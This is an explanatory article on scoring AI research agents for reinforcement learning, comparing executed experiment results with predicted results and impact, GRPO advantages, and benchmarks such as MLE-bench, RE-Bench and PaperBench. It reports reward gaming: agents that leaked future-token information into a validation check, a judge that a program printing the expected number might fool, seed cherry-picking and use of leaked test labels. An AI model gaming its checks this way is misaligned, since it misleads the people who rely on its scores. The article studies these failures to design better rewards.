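# Executed Experiment Results and Predicted Impact as Rewards for AI Research Agents

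## Two ways to score a research agent's work

A research agent is a language model that proposes ideas, writes code, runs experiments and reports findings, with or without human help. Developers can improve such an agent by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score (the reward), and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. An attempt at a mathematics problem can be scored against a known answer, but research has no answer key, so developers have to decide what counts as good work. They can use an execution reward, which is computed from what happened when the agent's code ran, or an impact reward, which comes from a model that forecasts how important the idea or finding will be.

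Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, gave language models a task in which proposals could be scored either by running them or by predicting their impact. The models received the code of an algorithm for training a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems. They had to propose changes that would make the algorithm work better in a fixed amount of training time. With the original code, the small model answered 48.0% of held-back problems correctly. During an automated search, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed removing two components that correct and limit each update. This change, with careful tuning of the settings, raised accuracy to 69.4%.

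A trainer could score that proposal by the accuracy measured after the run, 69.4%. A second model could instead read the proposal and the code and predict the accuracy, say 60%, without running anything. Or a model could predict how many citations a paper about the change would earn. Any of these numbers can serve as a reward, and the training procedure would handle each in the same way.

### Measured result, predicted result, predicted impact

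A measured result is the score that a program computes from a completed run. Even this score is an estimate, because the same change would score slightly differently with another random seed or data split. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 ideas for improving or worsening solutions to machine-learning competition tasks. They note that when an idea has only a small effect, whether the score improves or worsens may depend on the data split rather than the idea. A run therefore gives an estimate of the idea's effect on the chosen metric. That effect seems reasonably well defined. When two different models each implemented the same 66 ideas, 58 pairs of outcomes were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other, and 25 pairs were identical.

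A predicted result is a model's forecast of the score an experiment would produce, made without running the experiment. The model is called a result predictor. In one example from Bansal and colleagues, a baseline solution had a log loss of 0.432 (lower is better), and an agent proposed averaging the baseline's predictions with those of a second model. A result predictor must predict the new log loss before the experiment is run, and in this case the run produced 0.361.

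Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, write the relation between the two quantities as

$$\hat r(\tau) = r(\tau) + b(\tau) + \xi(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is one attempt by the agent, $r(\tau)$ is its measured score, and $\hat r(\tau)$ is its predicted score. The bias $b(\tau)$ is the error that would remain after averaging many forecasts of the same attempt, and the noise $\xi(\tau)$ is the part that averages to zero. Suppose that repeated forecasts for the proposal with a measured score of 69.4% average 62%, and that one forecast is 60%. The bias is then −7.4 points and the noise is −2 points. Without bias and noise, the predicted score would equal the measured score. Both therefore estimate the same thing, but they differ in error and in the resources they require, and running the experiment can reveal the prediction error.

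Forecasts that compare two ideas also belong in this category. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) studies how to predict which of two ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks, and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) addresses a similar question. "Success" in the second title refers to benchmark performance, which the paper contrasts with subjective criteria such as "excitement" and "novelty".

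Predicted impact has a different target. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define the impact of a paper $p$ as the citations it can expect over all future years:

$$I(p) = \lim_{N\to\infty} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[c_t(p)\right]$$

where $c_t(p)$ is the number of new citations in year $t$ after publication. In practice they cut the sum off at a finite horizon. An impact predictor is a model that forecasts this quantity or a relative of it, such as reviewers' scores or experts' choices. It too has bias and noise, but removing them yields a citation count. The accuracy of the trained model appears nowhere in the formula.

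The algorithm in the opening example, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows how much the two targets can differ. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO and reported that reinforcement learning with it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. Running the experiment could establish that gain, but not how widely other researchers would adopt the method. Two years later, Yang and colleagues described it as the most common objective for training agents at scale.

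There is also some statistical evidence that citations do not reliably track sound results. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy concluded in 2021 that papers whose findings fail to replicate are cited more. Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, re-examined their data with a model of yearly citation rates and found no relation between replication and citations in psychology, economics or social science. In medicine and machine learning, papers that replicated were cited more. But in machine learning, citation rates also rose with the number of tables and the number of references per page, and were lower for workshop papers, and none of these changes what an experiment achieves. The positive link gives some support to the hope that an impact predictor will favour sound work. The support is not strong, because Raff's own interests determined many of the machine-learning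 papers in the sample, and a result can replicate perfectly and still be tiny.

### Reinforcement learning in three steps

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), drawing a token, and repeating. The model's parameters fix those probabilities. Reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters in a loop:

1. The model makes a rollout, which is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final output. For a research agent, a rollout may include many rounds of writing code and reading what came back.
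2. Something assigns the rollout a reward. Usually this is a single number for the whole attempt.
3. An update changes the parameters so that the tokens in well-rewarded rollouts become more probable and those in badly rewarded ones less so.

The loop then starts again with the changed model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates it with a thermostat that begins by switching the heater on and off at random, earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and gradually learns a sensible rule. A language model has a large head start because it can already write plausible code before it receives any reward. In both cases, though, the reward is the only information about what the designer wanted. When a whole rollout receives a single number, the useful and pointless lines of code in it get equal credit, and training can distinguish them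 only over many rollouts.

### GRPO with four rollouts

Is an accuracy of 0.42 good or bad? The update needs something to compare it with. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to estimate the reward that the model should expect, and *DeepSeekMath* points out that this network is typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO does without it. The model makes several rollouts on the same prompt, and the group's average reward becomes the standard of comparison. Each rollout $i$ then has an advantage:

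$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens more probable, a negative one makes them less probable, and the size of the advantage sets the strength of the push. GRPO also clips the update, so that no token gains from moving outside a narrow band around its old probability, and it adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Clipping is one of the two components that the 69.4% proposal removed. It kept the group average.

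Suppose an agent makes four proposals for improving a training algorithm, and a bug makes the fourth crash when it is run. Its reward in the table is 0, which is what Si and colleagues give a failed run. The last two columns show what would happen if a result predictor supplied the rewards and missed the bug. All the numbers are invented.

| Proposal | Measured accuracy | Advantage | Predicted accuracy | Advantage |
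|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.96 | 0.55 | +1.10 |
| B | 0.50 | +0.53 | 0.47 | −0.37 |
| C | 0.42 | +0.18 | 0.41 | −1.46 |
| D (crashed) | 0 | −1.66 | 0.53 | +0.73 |

The measured rewards average 0.38 and their standard deviation is about 0.228, so proposal A gets (0.60 − 0.38) / 0.228, or +0.96. GRPO compares each result only with the others in its group. Training therefore reinforces proposal C, even though it does worse than the unmodified algorithm's 0.48, because the crash pulled the group's average down.

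The predicted rewards for A, B and C are within five points of the truth and in the right order. But one large error is enough to make training encourage the proposal that crashed and discourage B, which beat the original algorithm. Errors damage training only when they vary from one rollout to the next. A predictor that was ten points too low on every proposal would do no harm, because the average would also fall by ten points and every advantage would stay the same.

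Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how far apart the rewards are. Four proposals that score 0.480, 0.481, 0.482 and 0.483 receive the same advantages as four that score 0.48, 0.58, 0.68 and 0.78. If a different random seed could reorder the closely spaced group, the model is learning from chance, with advantages as large as those for the widely spaced group. Lambert describes a variant of GRPO that drops the division for a related reason, and Yang and colleagues also use the plain difference from the average. When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

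### Reward models and program checks

Where people can say which of two answers is better but cannot write down a rule for it, developers train a reward model. This is a model, usually adapted from a language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Its training data are typically pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. The most common kind, as Lambert explains, assumes that the probability of preferring response $i$ to response $j$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

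$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

A one-point gap in score means about a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring option, and equal scores mean an even chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The resulting scores are a proxy for what people want, and their accuracy depends on how representative the pairs were and how well the model generalised from them.

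Other tasks need no learned judge. Lambert gives two examples. In the first, the task is a sum whose answer is 77, and a program extracts the final number from the response and compares it with 77. In the second, the task is to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and unit tests run the code on inputs with known outputs. The reward is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails.

An execution reward is a program check, since a script reads the accuracy from the run's log. Result predictors and impact predictors are both learned judges. A predicted result has the same target as a measured result but, like predicted impact, is open to reward gaming, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. An agent that trains against a learned judge for long enough may find the kinds of proposal that the judge overrates.

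Agents can also exploit checks run by a program. In another task that Si and colleagues built, agents had to speed up the training of a small language model. Several times, they changed the model so that information about future tokens leaked into its predictions, which made the test meaningless. The researchers fixed this by rewriting the validation step to predict one token at a time. Somebody can find and repair a flaw like this in a few lines of code, whereas a learned judge's mistakes are spread over its parameters and may go unnoticed until an agent exploits them.

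### Cost, breadth and delay

The main reason to predict an experiment's result is that running the experiment takes time and hardware. Yang and colleagues explain that a server can generate many rollouts at once with shared computation, so adding one takes little extra work. But each execution needs its own isolated environment and its own time on real hardware, so the resources required grow in proportion to the number of rollouts. GRPO requires many executions because every rollout in a group needs a reward. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, which was manageable because the reward came from scoring a written solution. For the mathematics task in the opening example, Si and colleagues ran groups of 256 proposals on one graphics processor (GPU) each. For the language-model task, they ran groups of 128 on eight GPUs each, using 1,024 GPUs at a time. Each of those runs had 25 minutes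 of training time, so a single group could use about 427 GPU-hours.

Executing experiments costs money but gives only narrow evidence about an idea. Si and colleagues did not test whether their best ideas carry over to larger models or other datasets, and they say that gains at small scale may not transfer. They rewarded ideas only for effectiveness on one metric, so an idea that explained why the algorithm fails without improving it would have earned nothing extra. Benchmarks that score agents by running their code, such as MLE-bench and RE-Bench, cover more tasks but also measure performance on a set metric for each task.

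Citations can reflect value that no single metric captures, such as a method's usefulness to people working on other problems, but they arrive too late to reward new work. In Raff's analysis, most of the typical citation patterns began to have an effect only two years after publication, and no training run can wait that long to score a rollout. Tong and colleagues trained judges on citations to papers published through 2024, so any score those judges give to an idea from 2026 extrapolates from what researchers cited earlier.

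## Sorting research tasks by whether a run can settle them

How much it matters that runs are costly and narrow, or that citations arrive late, depends on the task, so a developer should sort the tasks before choosing a reward. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily someone can verify a solution. Wei lists five properties that help. People agree on what a good solution is, a check takes a few seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Machine-learning experiments rarely meet the demand for a check within seconds, since even a small training run takes minutes. For research tasks, four questions cover most of the same ground:

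1. Can a run produce the outcome? The developer should be able to name the number that a script would read at the end. If there is no such number, the task needs a learned judge or a human one, and the other questions do not arise.
2. How long does the run take, and what does it cost? The figure that matters is the cost of a whole group of rollouts. When that is too much, the developer can shrink the experiment or predict some of the results.
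3. Does the number capture the aim? A useful test is to imagine a person who cares only about the number, and ask whether the developer would be happy with that person's work. If not, the reward needs more checks or more datasets, or it should cover only part of the task.
4. Does a repeat give the same answer? The developer can run the unmodified baseline several times with different random seeds and compare the spread with the size of the improvements that the agent is likely to find.

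Noise raises the cost as well. Suppose the true scores of two proposals differ by $d$, and repeated runs of either proposal scatter around its true score with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the developer averages $n$ runs of each and the errors follow a normal distribution, the better proposal comes out ahead with probability

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When $d$ and $\sigma$ are both one percentage point, a single run of each proposal picks the better one about 76% of the time. Eight runs of each raise that to about 98%, at eight times the cost. Training can tolerate more noise than this, because errors that favour neither proposal tend to average out over many updates. A claim that one particular proposal is better has no such protection.

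### Eight kinds of research task

The table gives typical answers for eight kinds of task. Kaggle-style modelling, named after a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, means building a model to predict held-back data as accurately as possible.

| Task | Can a run produce the outcome? | Time and cost | Does the number capture the aim? | Does a repeat agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle-style modelling | Yes, a score on held-back data | Minutes to hours, often on one GPU | Yes, if the aim is to win the competition | Mostly, but small gains can depend on the data split |
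| Speeding up a training run | Yes, the time needed to reach a target error | Minutes to days, often on several GPUs | Mostly, but the gain may vanish in larger models | Mostly, on identical hardware |
| Reproducing a paper | Partly: a script can compare the numbers, but not so easily the methods | Hours to weeks | Partly: a wrong method can give the right number | Only as closely as the original experiment does |
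| Choosing the next experiment | Yes, the best score after a fixed budget | Hours to days per attempt | Yes, for experiments that aim at that score | Poorly for one choice, better over many attempts |
| Explaining a model's internals | Partly, by testing what the explanation predicts | Minutes to hours | Partly: correct predictions may not add up to understanding | Usually, for the same model and inputs |
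| Choosing a research problem | No, the outcome is the work that follows | Months to years | No single number does | Nobody can repeat the history |
| Theory building | Partly, through proof checks and tests of predictions | Seconds for many proof checks, years to learn whether the theory is useful | Partly: a correct theorem can be irrelevant | Yes, for proof checks |
| Conceptual safety research | Rarely | Usually no practical experiment | There is seldom a number | Experts often disagree |

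The row on a model's internals is perhaps the least obvious. Suppose an agent reports that a pattern of activity inside a language model represents negation. A run can suppress the pattern and test whether the model now mishandles sentences containing "not". A trainer could reward the accuracy of such predictions. But an agent might then produce thousands of correct but unrelated predictions that don't help anyone understand the model.

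Conceptual safety research includes questions such as whether a plan for overseeing a very capable AI system would work, before anyone has built such a system. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes it from alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended) that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods, and is especially optimistic about automating the latter. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, observe that many tasks in managing AI risk lack practical empirical feedback and require the kind of argument found in philosophy.

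A learned judge may not be reliable on these tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) describes "fuzzy" tasks as ones that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A model trained on those judgements is likely to learn the flaws too. The judgements are also noisy. Estimated agreement among experienced researchers was 77% for the pairs of safety proposals in Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026).

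A run can settle some safety research, though, so tasks shouldn't be sorted by field, with all safety research sent to a learned judge. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Public benchmarks already measure such failures, so a run could score each proposal.

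### Splitting one project into parts

Most projects contain several of these tasks at once. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a problem in which a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. The arrangement stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which can be written as

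$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a_{\text{student}} - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's accuracy, $a_{\text{student}}$ is the strong model's accuracy after training under weak supervision, and $a_{\text{ceiling}}$ is its accuracy after training on correct labels. If these are 60%, 75% and 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

In the search for better training methods, a run can score each method tried. A script computes the PGR, and each fine-tuning run takes less than two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

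The answers to the other two questions are less reassuring. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next one, so part of its score may have been luck that a fresh run would not repeat. A useful method also has to work beyond the original chat data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same project, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They tested only one simple way of eliciting the larger model's preferences, so this result is weak evidence against the method. A trainer could make the reward partly reflect how well a method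 works elsewhere by scoring each proposal on several datasets.

Human researchers still chose the problem, decided to use PGR as a proxy for progress on it, and built datasets that were hard to solve by shortcuts. None of the project's runs could show whether a small model teaching a larger one resembles a person supervising a superhuman system.

The researchers also gave each agent a different starting direction. A run can score this decision, even though it looks like a matter of pure judgement. When they launched a second group of nine agents without assigned directions, those agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Testing this one decision required running a whole extra group of agents.

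### Judging ideas before anyone runs them

When a run costs that much, experts can score the proposal instead. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how reliable such scores are in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They took ideas for new prompting methods (ways of wording and structuring a language model's input) from an earlier study. Human experts had written some of the ideas, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the others, and expert reviewers had scored them all as written proposals.

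The team then recruited 43 researchers to carry the ideas out. Each researcher named preferred topics and was randomly assigned an idea on one of them. In total, 19 of the assigned ideas came from humans and 24 from the AI. The researchers could change experimental details such as datasets and baselines, but not the core method. They worked for 103 hours on average and wrote short papers on the results. Then 58 expert reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from the AI, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. The table shows the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

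| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution and lower on all four afterwards. The AI ideas' scores fell more, and the difference is statistically significant on every measure. The human ideas' final lead is not significant if each idea counts once. If each review counts separately, the lead is significant on everything except novelty, but that test overstates the evidence because reviews of the same project reflect the same strengths and faults.

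Part of the explanation is that reviewers of a proposal often assumed the method would work, whereas reviewers of a finished project could see the results. Execution also exposed unrealistic plans. One AI idea, for prompting a model to take on different social and cultural roles, had excited a reviewer because it promised a study with native speakers. The researcher who carried it out replaced the study with ratings from a language model, and a later reviewer counted the missing human evaluation as a weakness. Researchers replaced human evaluations in this way for six AI ideas, but excluding those ideas did not change the main finding.

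For training, the average fall matters less than whether the judges put the AI ideas in the right order, because GRPO cancels any error that a whole group shares. The results for ordering are worse. Across the 24 AI ideas, the correlation between scores before and after execution was 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.32 for excitement, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation.

With so few ideas, both correlations are compatible with no relation. The approximate 95% interval for the effectiveness correlation is −0.25 to 0.54, so the reviewers' forecasts may have been moderately useful. The final scores are also opinions about results, and disagreement among reviewers pulls the correlations towards zero. The ideas covered only prompting methods, and the AI ones came from a 2024 model. Still, a high score from experts was not a good reason to skip the experiment. Si and colleagues later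 addressed this problem by using the system behind this reference's opening example to run AI-generated ideas automatically.

### Which part of research taste a run can score

Researchers call the judgement behind open-ended decisions "taste". Strategic taste is judgement about which problem to work on. Tactical taste is judgement about how to approach the chosen problem, including which experiment to run next. In the weak-to-strong project, people used strategic taste to pick the problem, and the agents needed tactical taste to decide which training methods to try.

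*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures a large part of tactical taste by its results. In each of its eight machine-learning tasks, the model under test describes experiments in words and reads the resulting reports. A second model, the same in every attempt, writes and runs the code, so differences in coding skill do not decide the outcome. An attempt ends after 40 hours of computation on one H100 GPU or 120 hours of elapsed time.

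The researchers keep the real tasks private but published an unused example. The model must select 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed script trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is the average prediction error across the languages, with each weighted equally. The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so the model must decide how much Zulu to include, how often to repeat it and which pages to discard. Testing each guess uses part of the budget.

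The main measure is a compute multiplier. If $C(s)$ is the GPU time needed to reach a score $s$, then

$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

where $s$ is the final score of whichever attempt did worse. If an expert's final score after 40 GPU-hours is one that the model had reached after 20, the multiplier is 2. At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each task, and the best attempt set the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results differ greatly from task to task. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert's.

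Experts were still better at deciding whether a result was real. In the transcripts the researchers reviewed, the strongest human attempts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed. An agent could learn the experts' habits from an execution reward, provided that the final score comes from test data the agent cannot see, because an agent that pursues lucky results would then waste its budget.

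A trainer would not need the experts. GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group, so the reward could be the final test score. That would be safer than the multiplier alone, which gives a model no extra credit for improving further after it passes the expert's best score. But one update on one task would cost $6,400, since a group of 64 full attempts would use 2,560 GPU-hours and the researchers assume a price of $2.50 an hour. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested forecasting the results of individual experiments, which might avoid some of the runs.

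Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether this kind of score depends on giving the agent a metric by hiding the scoring method and the validation data from the model on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057, though with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The models now had to build their own tests, and Opus 4.5 mostly built its tests from its training data, so they often predicted the real score poorly. A trainer who hides a metric can therefore reward an agent for working out what to measure, as long as someone has decided what counts as success.

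It is less clear that this reward would encourage new ideas. A model with web access labelled 540 of the models' submissions, and none contained a component absent from the literature. The experts' submissions contained no such component either, so the tasks or the 40-hour budget may favour combining and adjusting known methods.

Wen and colleagues question whether agents need taste if they can try enough different ideas. Their results give this some support, since nine agents with varied starting points far outperformed two experienced people. But trying many ideas helps only when there is a way to pick out the good ones, which in their project was the PGR.

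A trainer can thus use results to reward tactical taste wherever someone has fixed a problem and a measure of success, and the runs are affordable. This doesn't cover strategic taste or the choice of that measure. Olah, in *Research Taste Exercises*, points out that testing a research idea often takes months, so a person gets feedback only a few times a year. To avoid this wait, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. A score like this rewards an agent for anticipating what researchers will do next, but not for finding a better problem that they all overlooked.

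## Turning benchmark runs and reproductions into a score

Even with a problem and a metric fixed, a developer still has to decide how to convert a run's result into a reward. An accuracy of 0.86 might receive a reward of 0 because it falls short of a medal, or 0.8 because it covers four fifths of the distance to a strong solution. MLE-bench, RE-Bench and PaperBench convert results differently, and the choice of method affects which improvements an agent learns to make.

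### Medals and percentiles

In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) turned 75 Kaggle competitions into tasks that an agent can attempt offline. They began with 5,673 completed competitions, left out those that Kaggle vets less rigorously, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. The agent receives the competition's description and data and has up to 24 hours on one GPU to train a model and submit a file of the model's predictions.

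Kaggle often keeps the original test labels secret. In those cases the researchers set aside part of the public training data, normally a tenth, as a new test set whose labels the agent never sees. A program computes the competition's own metric on the agent's predictions and finds where the result would have placed on the final leaderboard. The agent can check during its run that its prediction file has the right format, but the check doesn't reveal the score.

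The main measure is the percentage of attempts that would have won a medal. In a competition with 1,000 teams or more, the top 10% earn at least bronze and the top 5% at least silver. Gold goes to the top ten teams, plus one more for every 500 that enter. In competitions with fewer than 250 teams, the top 40% earn a medal.

A medal doesn't show how far above or below the medal threshold an attempt scored. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) also reports a percentile, the percentage of human entries that did worse than the agent. For one analysis, Chan and colleagues used a linear scale where 0 is the score of the competition's sample submission and 1 is the score needed for gold. All these comparisons with people are approximate, because the agents often face a different test set and can use methods that did not exist when the competition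 ran.

### Distance between two solutions

RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues at the evaluation organisation METR published in 2024, consists of seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering. The tasks had no leaderboard of human entries to borrow, so the scale comes from two solutions. One is the working but weak solution that the agent starts with, and the other is a strong reference solution:

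$$s = \frac{y - y_{\text{start}}}{y_{\text{ref}} - y_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $y$ is the agent's raw result. In one task, the agent must make a fine-tuning script run faster while leaving the resulting model weights almost unchanged. If the original script took ten minutes and the reference solution took four, a script that took seven would score 0.5. An agent that beats the reference scores above 1.

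Agents did better than human experts on the same tasks when time was short, but the experts overtook them when everyone had longer. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern in *PaperBench*, where agents and people reproduced research papers. OpenAI's o1 led at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour, and the people were ahead after 24 hours. A score is therefore hard to interpret without its time budget. If a trainer keeps runs short to save money, the reward will mostly favour writing plausible code quickly, which o1 could already do, over the slower work of deciding what to improve.

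### Requirements in a rubric

Starace and colleagues chose 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning had selected for prominent presentation. The agent gets a paper and some clarifications from its authors. It must write code that reproduces the results, without looking at the authors' code, and supply a script that runs everything. Afterward, the researchers copy the code to a clean machine and run the script again, so that files left over from the agent's attempt can't be counted as results.

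A rubric defines success. The team wrote each rubric with one of the paper's authors, over several weeks. They began with a broad requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions, and kept splitting it until an expert could check each piece in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these final requirements, or about 416 per paper, of three types:

- Code: does the source code appear to implement the method correctly?
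- Execution: did the experiment run?
- Result: does the output show what the paper reports?

Each requirement passes (1) or fails (0). A parent's score is the average of its children's scores, weighted by importance, and the score at the top of the tree is the replication score. Suppose a rubric has one requirement for correct code, one for running it and one for matching the result, with weights of 1, 1 and 2. Correct code that runs but gives the wrong result then scores 2/4, or 0.5.

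Only the clean run is mechanical; a language model grades every requirement, because an expert would need tens of hours to grade one attempt by hand. The team tested several judges against human grades on attempts at five papers and adopted OpenAI's o3-mini, which agreed with the human grade about 83% of the time and cost $66 per attempt. If its errors were independent, averaging over 416 equally weighted requirements would leave a standard error of about two percentage points in the score.

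But errors that share a cause don't average out, and an agent in training could learn where the judge gives too much credit. For result requirements, for example, the judge reads the logs and output files but not the source code, so a program that merely prints the expected number might pass. The judge sees the source code when it grades the other two types of requirement, which should limit how much this trick can raise the score.

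Training on the full procedure would also be expensive. An attempt by o1 cost about $400, so a group of 64 attempts would cost about $30,000 with grading included. Starace and colleagues offer a cheaper version that skips the clean run and grades only the code. o1's scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, so grading the code alone was a poor substitute for running it.

### The same improvement on four scales

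Suppose a competition with 1,000 teams ranks entries by accuracy. A starting solution reaches 0.70 and a reference solution reaches 0.90. Many teams score between 0.84 and 0.86 because they built on the same public code. A paper on the same data reports 0.90, and a result passes the tiny rubric above if it is within 0.02 of that figure.

An agent whose model reaches 0.86 beats 80% of the teams but wins no medal. It scores 0.80 on the linear scale and 0.5 on the rubric. The table shows what an agent would gain from a 0.02 improvement at three levels. All the numbers are invented.

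| Accuracy | Any medal | Percentile | Linear scale | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 → 0.78 | 0 → 0 | 10 → 14 | 0.30 → 0.40 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| 0.84 → 0.86 | 0 → 0 | 45 → 80 | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| 0.87 → 0.89 | 0 → 1 | 88 → 96 | 0.85 → 0.95 | 0.5 → 1 |

The linear scale rewards all three improvements equally. The medal and the rubric reward only the last one, but an accuracy of 0.95 would win a medal and still fail the rubric because it doesn't match the paper. This is less of a problem in practice because many real rubric requirements specify a trend instead of a number. The percentile gives by far the most credit for passing the large group of teams in the middle, even though a team could do that by copying public code. A trainer who wants new methods might not want to reward that step the most.

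The differences also affect training. If four rollouts reach 0.76, 0.78, 0.84 and 0.86, none wins a medal, so under the medal reward every GRPO advantage is zero. The linear scale gives advantages of −1.21, −0.73, +0.73 and +1.21. The percentile gives −0.97, −0.83, +0.28 and +1.52, so most of the positive advantage goes to the rollout that passed the crowded part of the leaderboard.

GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, so the raw accuracies would give exactly the same advantages as the linear scale. The developer's choice of starting and reference solutions therefore makes no difference within a group, but it matters when somebody averages scores across tasks or when the training method skips the division. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, used a different training method and also saw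 no significant difference when they rescaled the reward to between 0 and 1.

A cap does change the advantages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes PostTrainBench Lite, a task in which an agent has five hours to improve a small language model. The reward increases linearly from 0 for the original model's performance to 1 for that of its developers' own instruction-tuned version, and is cut off at both ends. An agent that surpasses the instruction-tuned version therefore gets the same reward as one that only matches it.

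In the same document's NanoGPT task, the agent must train a small language model to a target quality as fast as possible. The reward is the fraction of the baseline's training time that the agent saves. If the baseline takes an hour, cutting it to 30 minutes earns 0.5, and halving it again to 15 minutes earns only another 0.25, although the second halving may well be harder. The best human solution scores 0.72, so it uses about 28% of the baseline's time. A developer who values each halving equally could base the reward on the logarithm of the training time instead.

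### When scores approach the ceiling

In 2024, the best agent that Chan and colleagues tested on *MLE-bench*, built on OpenAI's o1-preview, won a medal in 16.9% of competitions. By February 2026, the top entry on the benchmark's leaderboard had reached 77.8%, though its developers acknowledged that it used test labels leaked in some tasks. The best entries without known leakage scored 61.3%.

In October 2026, Brilliantov and colleagues reported that GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, had a medal rate of 62.5% on 30 of the competitions when it worked in one long session with a few simple tools. The best of four more elaborate systems, running the same model on the same hardware, reached 47.1%. In the strongest result on NatureBench, a newer set of open scientific problems, the best of an agent's runs beat the published state of the art on about 27% of tasks.

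For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI replaced the saturated tasks in MLE-bench with competitions from 2025 and 2026. The revised version has 72 problems and ranks an agent against a pool of strong AI-generated solutions instead of human entrants, but OpenAI describes it as closer to saturation than the original. OpenAI's suite for measuring AI self-improvement includes neither RE-Bench nor PaperBench. The first PaperBench results are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026 because they came from much older models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 21.0%, and on three of the papers o1 reached 26.6%, against 41.4% for the best human attempts after 48 hours.

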